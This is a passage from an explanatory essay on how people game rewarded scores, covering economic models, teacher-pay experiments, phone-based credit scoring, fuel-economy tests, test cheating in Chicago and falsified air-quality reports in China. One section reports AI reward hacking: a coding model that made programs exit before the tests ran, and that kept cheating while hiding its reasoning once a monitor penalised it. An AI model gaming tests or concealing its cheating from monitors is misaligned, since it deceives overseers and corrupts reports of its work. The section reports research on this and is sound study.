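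They add an example with two equally qualified groups, one of which can fake more easily. Without noise, the most accurate single bar misjudges a larger share of the smaller group, whether its members find faking easier or harder. The right amount of noise makes accuracy equal between the groups, and in some cases raises it overall. Noise moves the luck from the decision to the test. That may satisfy the law, but it doesn't remove the original complaint, since two equally able people can still get different results.

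The ministry has to pay followers enough to accept the risk of its coin toss, but people who apply for public housing get no such compensation.

The objection that followers will eventually learn the rule applies to a hidden, fixed formula. It is weaker against randomising, which works even if the leader publishes the odds. Problems arise when followers have to infer the odds from experience. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) studied followers who see only a limited number of the leader's past moves. They proved that in most games where the players' interests aren't directly opposed, even slight uncertainty about the odds spoils the ideal random commitment.

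The audit game from the discussion of commitment shows why. If the ministry audits a quarter of tests, a school that knows this is only just willing to teach rather than coach. But a school that estimates the rate from 20 past tests will see fewer than five audits 41 per cent of the time, and will then coach. The ministry's average payoff falls from −0.25 to −1.60, below the −1.33 it gets without commitment. If the ministry audits 45 per cent of tests, the school sees fewer than five audits only 2 per cent of the time, and the ministry's average payoff is −0.50.

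Muthukumar and Sahai recommend this kind of safety margin. They showed that as followers see more, the margin can shrink and the leader's payoff can approach the ideal. They also found that a leader can gain very little by misleading followers about its odds, so it generally has no good reason to hide them.

### Making gaming more expensive

A leader can also guard the score, for instance by supervising a test, changing its questions every year or installing automatic air pollution monitors. In the basic model, this raises κ. An audit might raise it from 1 to 4, for example.

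| | No audit | Audit, same slope | Audit, best slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of gaming, κ | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward slope | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Real work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gaming | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Surplus | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Share of first-best surplus lost | 1/2 | 5/16 | 1/5 |

The audit raises the surplus by 0.15, so it is worth having if it costs less than that. But the leader gets the full gain only by also raising the slope of the bonus. If the slope stays at 0.5, the audit adds only about 0.09, all from reduced gaming. The rest comes from additional real work, which was not worth encouraging while gaming was easy.

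Further guarding brings smaller gains. Raising κ from 4 to 7 would add less than 0.04 to the surplus. Even an audit that made gaming impossible would add only 0.10 to the surplus at κ = 4.

An example from Perez-Richet and Skreta gives one reason to model an audit this way. If the chance of detection and the size of the fine both rise in proportion to the amount of gaming, the expected fine rises with the square of that amount, as the cost of gaming does in the basic model. If the fine also has a fixed part, that part adds a constant cost to each unit of gaming, as the headteacher's conscience did, and may stop gaming altogether.

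The figure of 0.15 assumes that the whole extra cost of gaming is waste, such as the effort of hiding it. Fines aren't waste, because the leader receives them. If the audit works entirely through fines and the follower doesn't mind risk, the best slope is about 0.94 and the surplus is 0.47, so the audit is worth having if it costs less than 0.22.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also proved that raising the cost of faking never hurts a leader who uses the best faking-proof rule, and Braverman and Garg found the same for efficiency. But it may hurt some applicants. In the example with 100 applicants, doubling the cost of faking would let the leader run its lottery from 45 to 55 instead of from 40 to 60, which would help applicants just above 50 and hurt those just below.

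Guarding the score can also get in the way of real work, as when teachers have to document every lesson. If the audit that raises κ to 4 also raises the cost of real work by 25 per cent, the best surplus is about 0.30, and the audit is worth about 0.05 instead of 0.15.

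## Controlled experiments

How much gaming a rewarded score causes depends on the follower's costs, which the models so far take as given. To see how real followers respond, researchers can introduce a reward in randomly chosen places and compare them with the rest. They also need a second, unrewarded measure of the value, which followers have no reason to game. Two experiments with teachers' pay did this and reached different results. A third, with phone users in Kenya, compared a rule designed to anticipate gaming with a naive one.

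### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

In 1998, International Child Support (ICS), a Dutch charity, offered teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya prizes for their pupils' exam results. The 50 were chosen at random from 100 schools that the Ministry of Education considered in particular need of help. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) compared them with the other 50 during the scheme's two years and in the year after it ended.

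ICS averaged the marks of each school's pupils in grades 4 to 8 on the government's district exams. It gave one set of prizes to the schools with the highest averages and another to those that had improved most. Every teacher of those grades in a winning school received a prize. The prizes ranged from bed linen worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21 to 43 per cent of a typical month's salary. Twenty-four of the 50 schools won a prize.

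To prevent gaming, the charity counted only pupils who were already on the roll when the scheme began, so schools couldn't gain by recruiting strong candidates. It also gave absent pupils a mark of 0 in English and 15 in each of the other six subjects, where guessing would probably earn 25. A headteacher therefore had nothing to gain by keeping weak pupils at home on exam day.

ICS set its own exams in both groups of schools as a separate measure of learning. These exams did not affect the prizes. The table shows how the prize schools differed from the comparison schools in the second year, when teachers had already seen how the scheme worked.

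| Outcome in the second year | Difference in prize schools |
|---|---|
| Marks as the prize formula counted them | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Share of pupils who sat the government exams | +7.0 percentage points |
| Government exam marks of those who sat | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Marks on the ICS exams | −0.02 standard deviations |
| Classes with extra exam-preparation sessions | +7.4 percentage points |
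| Teacher attendance | +0.2 percentage points |

A gain of 0.22 standard deviations would move a median pupil to about the 59th percentile. About two thirds of the gain came from having more pupils sit the exams. Persuading an average pupil to sit them raised that pupil's counted mark by about 25 points out of 100. Among pupils who sat the exams, the scheme raised marks by about 1.7 points. One extra candidate therefore raised a school's score as much as that improvement in the marks of 15 pupils. The rule that stopped schools from hiding weak pupils had made recruiting candidates the easiest way to raise the score.

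These candidates were already attending school, since the scheme did not reduce the dropout rate. Sitting an exam may have given them some useful practice, but Glewwe and colleagues don't count it as a gain in learning.

Some of the remaining third probably came from better exam technique. In preparation sessions, teachers told pupils not to leave multiple-choice questions blank. On the ICS English exam, the scheme improved answers to the harder multiple-choice questions, of which there were only four, more than answers to fill-in-the-blank questions. Across both years, the largest gains were in the paper on geography, history and Christian religion, which arguably requires the most memorising.

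The teachers did little else differently. On unannounced visits, about a fifth of them were absent in both groups of schools. Observers who sat in on lessons found no significant difference in how they taught, and pupils reported no more homework. But 75 per cent of the teachers said they had set more homework because of the scheme, so evaluators who relied on their word would have mistaken gaming for real work.

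The experiment is best suited to measuring the score gap. Marks under the prize formula rose by 0.22 standard deviations, while marks on the unrewarded ICS exams did not rise. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the difference between the effects on the government and ICS exams is not statistically significant. The format of the ICS exams also changed between years. In the first year they were multiple-choice, like the government's, and the scheme's estimated effect on both was about 0.05 standard deviations. In the second year pupils mostly had to fill in blanks. The difference in results could therefore reflect the format as well as the reward, though that would still suggest that pupils had learned technique more than the subject.

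Glewwe and colleagues did not measure the burden of the extra sessions on teachers, so the lost surplus can't be calculated from their results. However, they found no sign that the sessions had displaced other teaching.

### Bonuses for Indian teachers

In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) found a much more favourable result in rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers received bonuses based on how much their pupils' average marks improved on tests that outsiders administered. The average bonus was 3 per cent of annual pay.

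The experiment covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), a summary on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Schools were randomly assigned to pay bonuses to individual teachers, pay bonuses to the whole staff, get an extra teacher, get a grant, or get nothing and serve as a comparison group.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the comparison group in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. These tests determined the bonuses, so the gains alone can't rule out gaming. But Glewwe and colleagues, who compare the Indian results with their own, report that pupils in the bonus schools also did better in subjects that carried no bonus and on questions in an unfamiliar format designed to measure conceptual understanding.

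The stronger evidence is that marks rose in the unrewarded subjects. They should have fallen if teachers had neglected those subjects to work on mathematics and language, as the critics of test-based pay whom Holmstrom and Milgrom describe had feared. Glewwe and colleagues point out, however, that some of the questions were multiple-choice. Pupils might have learned exam technique in preparation sessions and then used it in every subject, in which case marks in the unrewarded subjects would overstate learning too.

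PDEL's *Teacher Performance Pay*, a summary from the University of California, San Diego, reports no evidence of harmful gaming and no difference in the number of pupils who left. It also reports that the bonuses were three times as cost-effective as an extra teacher or a grant. That comparison does not include the first best, so the lost surplus remains unknown.

### Why the results differed

Neither experiment varied the conditions that the models identify as important, so any explanation of the contrast is an interpretation.

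Teachers in both countries responded in similar observable ways, holding more preparation sessions without improving their attendance. The difference may therefore lie in how the sessions affected pupils. Baker's condition compares how much an extra hour raises marks with how much it raises learning. If the Indian tests were harder to pass by technique alone, the same bonus would have paid for more hours that raised both marks and learning.

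The subjects may also have complemented one another. A child who reads better can learn more from a science lesson, so a bonus for language might make it easier to teach science. If complementarity were strong, we would expect gains in unrewarded subjects.

Kenyan teachers also had an unusually easy way to raise the score, which was to have more pupils sit the exams. Under the prize formula, each additional average candidate earned a school about 25 points, however little that candidate had learned that year. A formula based only on the marks of those who sat the exams would have removed this reward but restored the incentive to keep weak pupils away.

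Glewwe and colleagues suggest another explanation. Limited rewards for a school's average performance may prompt only actions that take little effort, while strong rewards for individual teachers may bring lasting learning. This resembles the earlier example with constant costs, in which only the larger bonus led to any lessons. But this explanation can't be complete, because the Kenyan prizes were worth roughly 2 to 4 per cent of a year's pay, close to the Indian average, although only about half of the schools won one. In India, according to PDEL, group bonuses also worked as well as individual ones in the first year and fell behind only later.

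A competition for prizes also has the weakness of a threshold, since a teacher whose school seems certain to win or lose gains nothing by teaching an extra hour. Glewwe and colleagues thought most teachers would have felt they had a chance of winning. They also mentioned differences in teacher training and in how the two studies measured learning.

Chance is less likely to explain the whole contrast between the Kenyan and Indian results. Based on the more precise estimate, the scheme's effect on the unrewarded Kenyan exams was probably between −0.14 and +0.11 standard deviations. That range allows for a modest gain in learning, but not one as large as the Indian gains in the rewarded subjects.

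### Phone users in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that assess customers by how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app to test whether a rule designed to account for gaming works better in practice. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so their app paid people for seeming to have a particular trait, such as a high income.

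One experiment involved 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded more than 1,000 features of how each person used their phone, and a survey recorded their income and other traits. Participants then earned up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10), depending on a rule's prediction of a trait from up to three of those features. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so the estimation model applies.

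#### Measuring the cost of gaming

To design an anticipating rule, Björkegren and colleagues had to know how easily people could change each kind of behaviour. They first measured each person's natural behaviour during weeks in which the app paid the same whatever people did. In other weeks, they offered randomly chosen people a reward for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. If the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change, as in the basic incentive model, the number of extra actions equals the reward per action divided by a cost parameter. The researchers chose the reward and observed the extra actions, so they could solve for the cost parameter. With rewards in US cents, the estimates were 0.035 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. A reward of 1 cent per action would therefore lead a person to send about 29 more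 texts a week, but to make only two more calls and receive about one more, which depends on somebody else deciding to ring.

Gaming ability also varied between people. Those at the 90th percentile could change their behaviour twice as easily as those at the 10th. People who said they had advanced technical skills found it only 9 per cent easier than others, so most of the variation came from something the survey didn't capture. In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming is harmful because people vary in this way.

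The results supported the assumption about costs fairly well. Responses rose roughly linearly with the reward, as the formula implies, although people reacted less to deductions than to payments. The data were too noisy to show how a reward for one behaviour affected others, so the researchers set those effects to zero.

#### The naive and anticipating rules

The naive rule came from a standard statistical method that predicts a trait from natural behaviour. To identify high earners, it paid 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added a little for each text received. The anticipating rule paid 0.54 cents for each call but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It replaced the payment for texts received with a similar deduction for texts sent or received in the evening, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

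This flattens the weights selectively, reducing the weight on texts sent by nearly three quarters but the weight on calls made by only 13 per cent.

In the final weeks of the experiment, people were randomly assigned a rule and either shown it or not. Some learned only which trait the app was trying to detect. Others also saw the formula and had a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical difference (root mean squared error) between what the app paid and what it should have paid given each person's true trait, pooled across all traits.

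| | Naive rule | Anticipating rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody games | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Expected if people see the rule and game it | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual, rule visible | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the rule, the anticipating rule had an error 11 per cent lower than the naive rule, a statistically significant difference. When they couldn't, the two rules did about equally well. Björkegren and colleagues also found that, compared with keeping the naive rule hidden, publishing it raised the error by 23 per cent, while publishing the anticipating rule raised it by 9.3 per cent. Anticipating gaming therefore removed 59 per cent of the increase in error caused by publishing the rule, with a standard error of 18.7 percentage points.

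The experiment also provides an unusually direct measure of forecast error, though for accuracy instead of surplus. A naive leader would have expected an error of $3.66 and got $4.64, while the anticipating leader expected $4.02 and got $4.13. The model predicted that gaming would add $4.12 to the naive rule's error, but the actual increase was only $0.98. People may have put less effort into gaming complicated rules than simple ones, or the caps on payments may have limited the harm from gaming. A leader who relied on the model would have chosen the better rule but greatly overestimated its benefit.

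Even without gaming, both rules made large errors because phone use is a weak predictor of people's characteristics. It explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income. For the income challenge alone, the anticipating rule reduced the error from $3.68 to $3.48 when people could see the rule. But there were fewer than 100 weekly observations under each rule, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

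Participants who saw how the app identified high earners made about 14 more calls a week than usual and sent about 18 fewer texts, which is what the formula rewarded. Those who had to guess did the opposite on average, making fewer calls and sending more texts. These estimates all have wide margins of error, but they suggest that hidden rules did better here partly because people didn't know what a high earner's phone use looked like.

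The error in payments leaves out what people spent on gaming, but the estimated costs allow a rough calculation. For someone of ordinary technical skill, the best response to the naive income rule would cost about 3 cents a week, and the best response to the anticipating rule less than 1 cent. The proportional saving is large, but both amounts are trivial compared with the payment error. This may not be true of schemes where gaming takes up a teacher's evenings.

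#### How far the result extends

Björkegren and colleagues favoured traits for which the two rules differed substantially, rather than a random sample, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). This made the comparison more informative, but it probably also made the benefit of anticipating larger than it would be for a typical trait.

Measuring how hard each behaviour is to change through months of paid challenges is expensive, so the researchers also asked people directly. A rule for income based on these answers captured about four fifths of the predicted improvement, but a rule for intelligence captured none. The researchers calculated both figures from their model and never used these rules to pay anyone.

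They didn't field-test a leader that retrains its model either, although many companies retrain theirs regularly. In one simulation with three behaviours, retraining never settled on one rule. It alternated between a rule that relied heavily on the easily gamed behaviour and one that almost ignored it, and both did very badly once people responded. The parameters were chosen to make gaming matter a great deal, so the simulation shows only that retraining can fail.

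### Trained models

Researchers who train AI systems can often record both the score and something closer to the goal for every output, which is rarely possible in a school. The standard early experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). A reward model learns from people's preferences to predict how much they would like an answer, and developers use its predictions as the score when they train a chatbot.

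Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model to score well on one of the smaller models. The score on the smaller model kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

One way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, they found that the gold reward closely followed the formula

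gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the system's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Surplus follows a curve of the same shape in the basic incentive model, but it falls there because the follower's costs rise, whereas here the value itself falls.

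The "true" reward in this experiment was a model, so the results measure the gap between two reward models rather than between a score and what people want. If both models shared a flaw, such as a preference for long answers, the experiment would not detect it.

Later work has used goals that are easier to check. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model being trained on programming tasks. The goal was working code, and the score depended on whether the code passed a set of tests. The model found ways to pass without solving the task, for example by making the program exit before the tests had run. It often stated this plan in its written reasoning, where a second model could spot it.

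The researchers then tried to prevent gaming by penalising reasoning that the second model flagged. With enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Unlike the audit in the basic model, this penalty mainly discouraged *visible* gaming, and the gap remained but became harder to measure.

Gaming also affects attempts to measure what finished systems can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. It considered neither figure robust. The choice of how to count cheating changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, so anyone who quotes a time horizon for such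 a system needs to say how cheating was counted.

### Time and the leader's interests

Followers take time to learn how a rule works. In Kenya, the effect on scores under the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second. Some teachers apparently discovered at the first prize ceremony that absent pupils had reduced their chances of winning. A one-year study would have underestimated the teachers' response. In the year after the prizes ended, the effect on formula scores was almost zero.

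Everyone knew that the Kenyan scheme was temporary. If it had been permanent, teachers might have invested more in lasting learning or found better ways to game the scheme. The Indian experiment lasted longer. Muralidharan (2011) reported in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language. This is evidence that the benefits don't quickly wear off, but five years is short compared with a teacher's career.

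The researchers in the phone experiment tried to speed up participants' learning. They asked focus groups for the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with every participant, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). That helps, but it can't reproduce what happens when gaming becomes a business. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who studied a lender's decisions for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

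A permanent scheme might also change who becomes a teacher. Glewwe and colleagues thought this effect would be small in Kenya, where qualified people were already waiting for teaching posts, but it could matter elsewhere. A small experiment can also make exam technique look more valuable than it would be nationwide. If pupils in 50 schools learn to guess better, some may win secondary-school places from pupils elsewhere, but teaching the same technique in every school would not add any places.

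Finally, these experiments assigned followers to rules at random, but they did not randomly select the leaders or the leaders' goals. The charity and the researchers wanted to know whether their schemes worked, and they paid for separate measures that could show if the schemes had failed. When teachers at one Kenyan school colluded with exam monitors to help pupils cheat, the school became ineligible for that year's prizes. A ministry that had promised voters higher marks would have had less reason to look for the cheating, and might not have paid for a second exam.

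## Observation of schemes in use

Governments and companies run most schemes that reward a score, and fines, promotions or jobs depend on the result. They rarely choose at random who faces the reward. As in the experiments, a researcher needs a second measurement that the follower couldn't easily influence. Without random assignment, she also needs some reason to think that the reward, rather than something else that changed around the same time, made the two measurements diverge.

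### Reporting at the right moment

In the late 1980s, American job-training agencies earned awards for good results, such as a high share of trainees employed when they left the programme. The government wanted the training to raise people's employment and earnings. An agency could improve its results by training people better, but it also had some freedom over when to report each trainee's outcome.

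Suppose an agency wins an award if at least 60 per cent of the trainees it reports on in a year are in work. With 55 of its 100 trainees in work, it falls short. If it keeps ten of the jobless trainees enrolled so that they count in next year's results instead, it can report 55 out of 90, or 61 per cent, and win without helping anyone else find a job.

If strategic reporting were only an accounting matter, awards would go to the wrong agencies but little would be wasted. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, asked whether it also took staff time and other resources away from training. They concluded that it harmed the programme's true goal. In the model's terms, gaming reduced the value as well as inflating the score. However, a similar pattern could arise if badly run agencies train people poorly and also have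 more failures to hide.

Gaming doesn't always do such damage. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied job-placement contracts as they moved from partly to wholly performance-based pay. Providers gamed the contracts, partly by favouring clients who were easy to place, but this had little effect on the programme's outcomes. Full performance pay seemed to bring more placements for the more employable clients, though their jobs lasted no longer. Whether that is a success depends on whether the government wanted placements or lasting jobs.

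### A before-and-after test

Followers usually hide their gaming, so Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming* proposes a test that doesn't require observing it. The researcher measures the correlation between the score and the true goal before and after the leader starts to reward the score. A fall in the correlation indicates gaming.

Comparing how score and value are related before and after a scheme starts tests the model directly. In the basic incentive model, gaming equals b/κ, so there is none while the reward slope b is zero. Data from before the reward therefore show the relationship when nobody has a reason to game. If nothing but b changes when the scheme starts, any weakening of the relationship must come from followers' responses to the reward.

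In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example of a search engine, each site's score equals its relevance if the engine ignores the score, so the correlation between score and relevance is 1. If the engine gives the score a weight of 1, the score equals relevance plus gaming ability, and the correlation falls to 0.71.

The fall depends on owners differing in their ability to game the score, so the test can miss gaming that all owners do to the same extent, however much it costs.

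The correlation between score and value can also fall when a scheme works well, which gives a false sign of gaming. Suppose the value that agencies achieve has a standard deviation of 2, and the score adds random error with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then 0.89. If the reward prompts the weakest agencies to catch up, so that the standard deviation of the value falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.71 without any gaming.

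Courty and Marschke applied the test to a public-sector organisation and found evidence consistent with distortion. They titled the published version *A general test for distortions in performance measures*. "Distortions" is a safer word than "gaming" because the correlation could also fall if followers neglect work that the score doesn't cover.

Economic conditions may also change when a scheme starts. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* applies the test to company pay measures such as economic value added, which is profit after deducting the cost of capital. To allow for changes in the economy and for firms choosing their own pay measures, it uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among firms that adopt a measure with the change among other firms.

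### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of the new cars that each carmaker sold. It passed the limit into law in 2009 and began to enforce it in 2012. No carmaker met the limit when the EU announced it, and fines would have averaged 1,250 euros per car sold if carmakers had changed nothing. Several countries also began to tax cars by their emissions.

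The score came from a laboratory test of fuel consumption, in which a driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on a kind of treadmill. Carmakers could improve it by making their cars more efficient or by selling more efficient models in greater numbers. But they also paid the testing companies, and the rules didn't expressly forbid them from modifying the test car. According to industry accounts, they removed side mirrors and optional equipment, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to perform well at the speeds used in the test.

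*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) provides a second measurement, using records from a Dutch fuel-card company. Drivers swiped a card and typed in their mileage each time they filled up. After removing unreliable entries, Reynaert and Sallee had 24 million transactions by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015, from which they could work out how much fuel each type of car used on the road.

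Cars released around 1998 used about 12 per cent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55 per cent more. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

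Changes in how people drove probably don't explain the rising gap. Most of these drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, but that would explain a rise only if their habits had changed. Reynaert and Sallee could compare cars from different years on the road in the same month, which rules out explanations such as worse traffic. Efficient cars might also encourage careless driving because fuel costs less per kilometre, but then the gap should have grown faster for diesels than for petrol cars, and it didn't.

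Their evidence still rests mainly on timing, because every carmaker came under the rule at once, leaving no unregulated group for comparison. Some fuel-saving technology may also work better in the laboratory than on the road. If carmakers installed it in good faith, the score gap would be just as large, but less of it would be deliberate.

The gap rose for all ten brands they compared, and it varied no more between models than before. A correlation test can miss this kind of gaming. If every rating in a given year understates fuel use by about the same percentage, the ratings still rank the cars correctly, and only comparing the levels of rated and actual fuel use reveals the problem.

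#### Who gained and who lost

Carmakers saved the cost of complying, and most of the promised reduction in emissions did not happen. The effect on car buyers is less obvious. Those who believed the ratings sometimes chose the wrong car, but they also paid less for it if carmakers passed on some of the savings.

Reynaert and Sallee simulated the 2007 Dutch car market to compare these effects. They assumed that the ratings had to improve by 5 per cent, that carmakers achieved this entirely by gaming, and that buyers fully believed the ratings. The table shows how gaming affected buyers, in euros per household, compared with honest behaviour.

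| How honest carmakers would have behaved | Choosing the wrong car | Price effect | Total for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard to meet | −17 | −7 | −24 |
| Changed prices to sell more efficient cars | −17 | +232 | +215 |
| Added cheap fuel-saving technology | −17 | −358 | −375 |
| Added technology at a steeply rising cost | −16 | +142 | +126 |

Gaming helps buyers when honest compliance would have been expensive, but it hurts them if the technology they missed out on would have saved them more on fuel than it added to the car's price.

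These totals leave out effects on the climate. In the second row, gaming raised average emissions per car by 6.3 per cent compared with honest compliance. That is slightly more than the reduction the standard was meant to achieve, because buyers who believed the ratings paid less attention to fuel use and bought cars that used more fuel.

Gaming can still raise total surplus if the leader has set a bad rule. In the simulation, meeting the standard by selling a different mix of cars raised the median price by 1,860 euros. This change would be worthwhile only if avoiding a tonne of carbon were worth at least 286 euros, and most estimates are well below that. The false ratings in the Dutch data therefore show a large score gap, but they don't show how much surplus Europe lost.

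The simulation also suggests why no carmaker stayed honest. A firm that was the only one to game raised its profits by 20 per cent without a standard and by 38 per cent with one. With a standard, a firm that stayed honest while all its rivals gamed lost 16 per cent of its profits.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Chicago's schools gave pupils a multiple-choice test every year, but until 1996 little depended on the results. The city then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school that stayed on probation could be closed and its staff dismissed. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum mark to move up to the next grade.

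Teachers could raise scores by teaching better, by giving pupils the answers, or by correcting wrong answers on the sheets afterwards. Staff could easily change answers because they routinely "cleaned" the sheets before handing them in, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating in the test answers of every pupil in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000. One was an unusually large rise in a class's marks followed by an unusually small rise, or a fall, the next year. Pupils who had really learned should keep most of the gain, so the next year's test served as a second measurement.

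The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry might correct pupils' answers to the same block of questions, leaving a run of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's past and future marks and background to calculate how likely the pupil was to give each answer. They then searched every class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also looked for pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

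An honest class can show either sign, suspicious answers or unusual swings in its marks. Among classes whose answers were at most moderately suspicious, the two signs were only weakly related. If all teachers were honest, the relationship should have stayed weak among the classes with the most suspicious answers, but the share of those classes with unusual swings rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt took the excess over the expected share as their estimate of cheating, which came to 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year.

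#### The retest

In 2002 the city let them check their method. A few weeks after the ordinary test, it retested more than 100 classes under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows how much each group's marks had risen since the previous year, according to each test.

| Type of class | Reading, ordinary test | Reading, retest | Maths, ordinary test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
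| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

In reading, the most suspicious classes lost more than half of their gains. Any drop in pupils' effort on the retest can't explain much of this fall, because classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept nearly all of their gains. A random group of classes lost only 2.3 points.

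The cheating was serious where it occurred, but it probably had little effect on the city's average. Jacob and Levitt detected cheating in at most about 2 per cent of classes on any single test. If it added 16 points to the marks in those classes, it raised the city's average by about 0.3 points, compared with an ordinary yearly gain in reading of 14.3.

The real figure may be higher, because the method misses much of the cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering answer sheets themselves. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the change only 4 per cent of the time. When they corrected six for half the class, it detected fewer than 60 per cent of cases. False accusations seem to have been rare, since the method flagged simulated good teachers whose classes made the same gain as in the second test only 2 per cent of the time.

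#### How cheating varied with incentives

After the reforms, cheating increased in classes with low marks, which were most at risk. Jacob and Levitt counted about 1.1 per cent of classes as cheating on any single test by their strictest definition. For a class one standard deviation below the average, each of the two policies raised the likelihood of cheating by roughly half a percentage point. Classes with high marks showed no significant change.

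Cheating was also more common where it was easier or offered a greater benefit, as the model predicts. It was about 65 per cent less common in classes that combined two or more year groups, where a teacher would have had to deal with different tests and answers. It was about 50 per cent more common where teachers supervised their own pupils' tests, and it rose with the share of pupils whose marks counted towards the official results.

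Part of the increase after 1996 could reflect easier detection. The method detects cheating only in classes with large gains, so if the reforms also improved teaching in weak classes, more of the weak classes where cheating occurred would have had gains large enough to be detected. This seems unlikely to account for the whole pattern, because better teaching wouldn't explain why cheating was rarer in mixed classes.

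### Air-quality reports in China

Chinese city officials improve their chances of promotion by meeting targets set by the central government, and cleaner air became an important target. Until 2012, local bureaus collected readings from their own monitors and sent them to the central government, which didn't check them. Officials could reduce pollution, though this might hurt the local economy. They could also leave out readings from the worst hours or report a lower number.

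The central government then connected the monitors to a system that transmits readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) examines this change at 654 stations in 123 cities. The targets stayed in place while gaming became harder, as in the earlier calculation of the value of an audit. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) also stayed the same.

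Greenstone and colleagues compared reported pollution just before and just after each city automated its stations. On average, reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after automation, which suggests that the earlier reports had left out about a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump, so the air had probably not suddenly worsened.

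Many cities automated on the government's deadline of 1 January, so winter weather could have caused the jump in reported pollution. Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for the month and the weather. The satellite readings also count against this explanation, although they were monthly and couldn't capture day-to-day changes. Other cities automated earlier, and some may have chosen a clean season to hide the jump, which would make the estimate too low.

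A change in the rules for missing data is harder to rule out as an explanation for the jump in reported pollution. The new system required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily average, instead of 12. If instruments had tended to fail in heavy smog, more complete data would have raised the average even if earlier reports had been honest. But instruments of the same kind should fail at similar rates in similar smog, and the jump varied greatly between cities. Of the 74 cities with separate estimates, 33 had significantly under-reported pollution, 12 of them by more than 75 micrograms. Under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

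The false reports may also have harmed residents who relied on them. After automation, online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply and stayed high. But the government was publicising the dangers of pollution at the same time, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to the new numbers.

An earlier study, *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013), looked at the cities' own reports from 2001 to 2010 for a break at the cut-off below which a day counted as a "blue-sky day". It found a suspicious break in about half of the cities. Without a second measurement, however, this method detects only manipulation around the cut-off. A city that reduced every reading by a third would show no break.

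#### Paying the monitor

Automation made gaming harder but didn't end it. Local bureaus still ran the automatic stations, and some officials sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into them. If other cities were already doing this when they automated, their earlier reports had understated pollution by more than the jump in reported pollution that Greenstone and colleagues found.

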